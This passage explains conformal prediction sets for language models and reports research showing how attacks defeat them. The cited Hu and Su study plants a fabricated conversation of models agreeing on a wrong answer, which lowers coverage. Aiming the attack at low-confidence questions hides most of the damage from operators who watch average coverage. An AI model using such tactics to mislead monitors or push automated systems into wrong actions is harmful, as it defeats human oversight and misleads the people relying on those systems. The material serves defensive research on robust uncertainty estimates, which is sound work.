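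The answer sets that Xin and colleagues tested on paraphrases come from conformal prediction, which guarantees that a set includes the right option with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer takes questions with known answers, records the probability the model gives each right answer, and sets a cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new question, the set contains every option whose probability reaches the cut-off. The guarantee holds for any model, as long as the new questions come from the same distribution as those used to set the cut-off.

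An attack breaks this condition by lowering the probability of the right option until that option drops out of the set. According to *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues first extended the guarantee to attacked inputs in 2022. The usual remedy is to use a certificate to find how far an attack could have lowered a score, then relax the cut-off by that amount.

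Suppose the cut-off is 15%, and the scores come from a text classifier smoothed with 90% deletion. Replacing one word can lower a score by 10 points, so the cut-off has to fall to 5%. Replacing two can lower it by 19 points, so the set has to include every option and gives the user no information. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) also describes the sets from smoothing as often too large.

Ordinary conformal prediction can fail when language models read each other's answers. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set the cut-off for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. When they then added a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, the share of prediction sets that included the right answer fell from 90% to 74%.

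An attacker can also hide most of the damage from an operator who monitors only average coverage. When Hu and Su combined the four models and attacked only the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence, coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. This attack didn't require knowing the right answers.

The failure also affects systems that answer on their own when the set contains a single option and otherwise ask a person. Hu and Su looked at questions on which the fabricated conversation had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The combined system acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of these cases, compared with 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model.

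The word-edit certificates proved so far cover too few edits to help, because the false conversation adds about 40 words. Setting a separate cut-off for each model still left coverage between 61% and 74% for three of the four. Recalibrating the combined system on questions that already included the false conversation restored coverage to 90%, but the developer has to anticipate the attack, and the prediction sets become much larger. The system then answered only 3.6% of the attacked questions without asking a person, compared with 44.6% of questions with the original cut-off and no attack.
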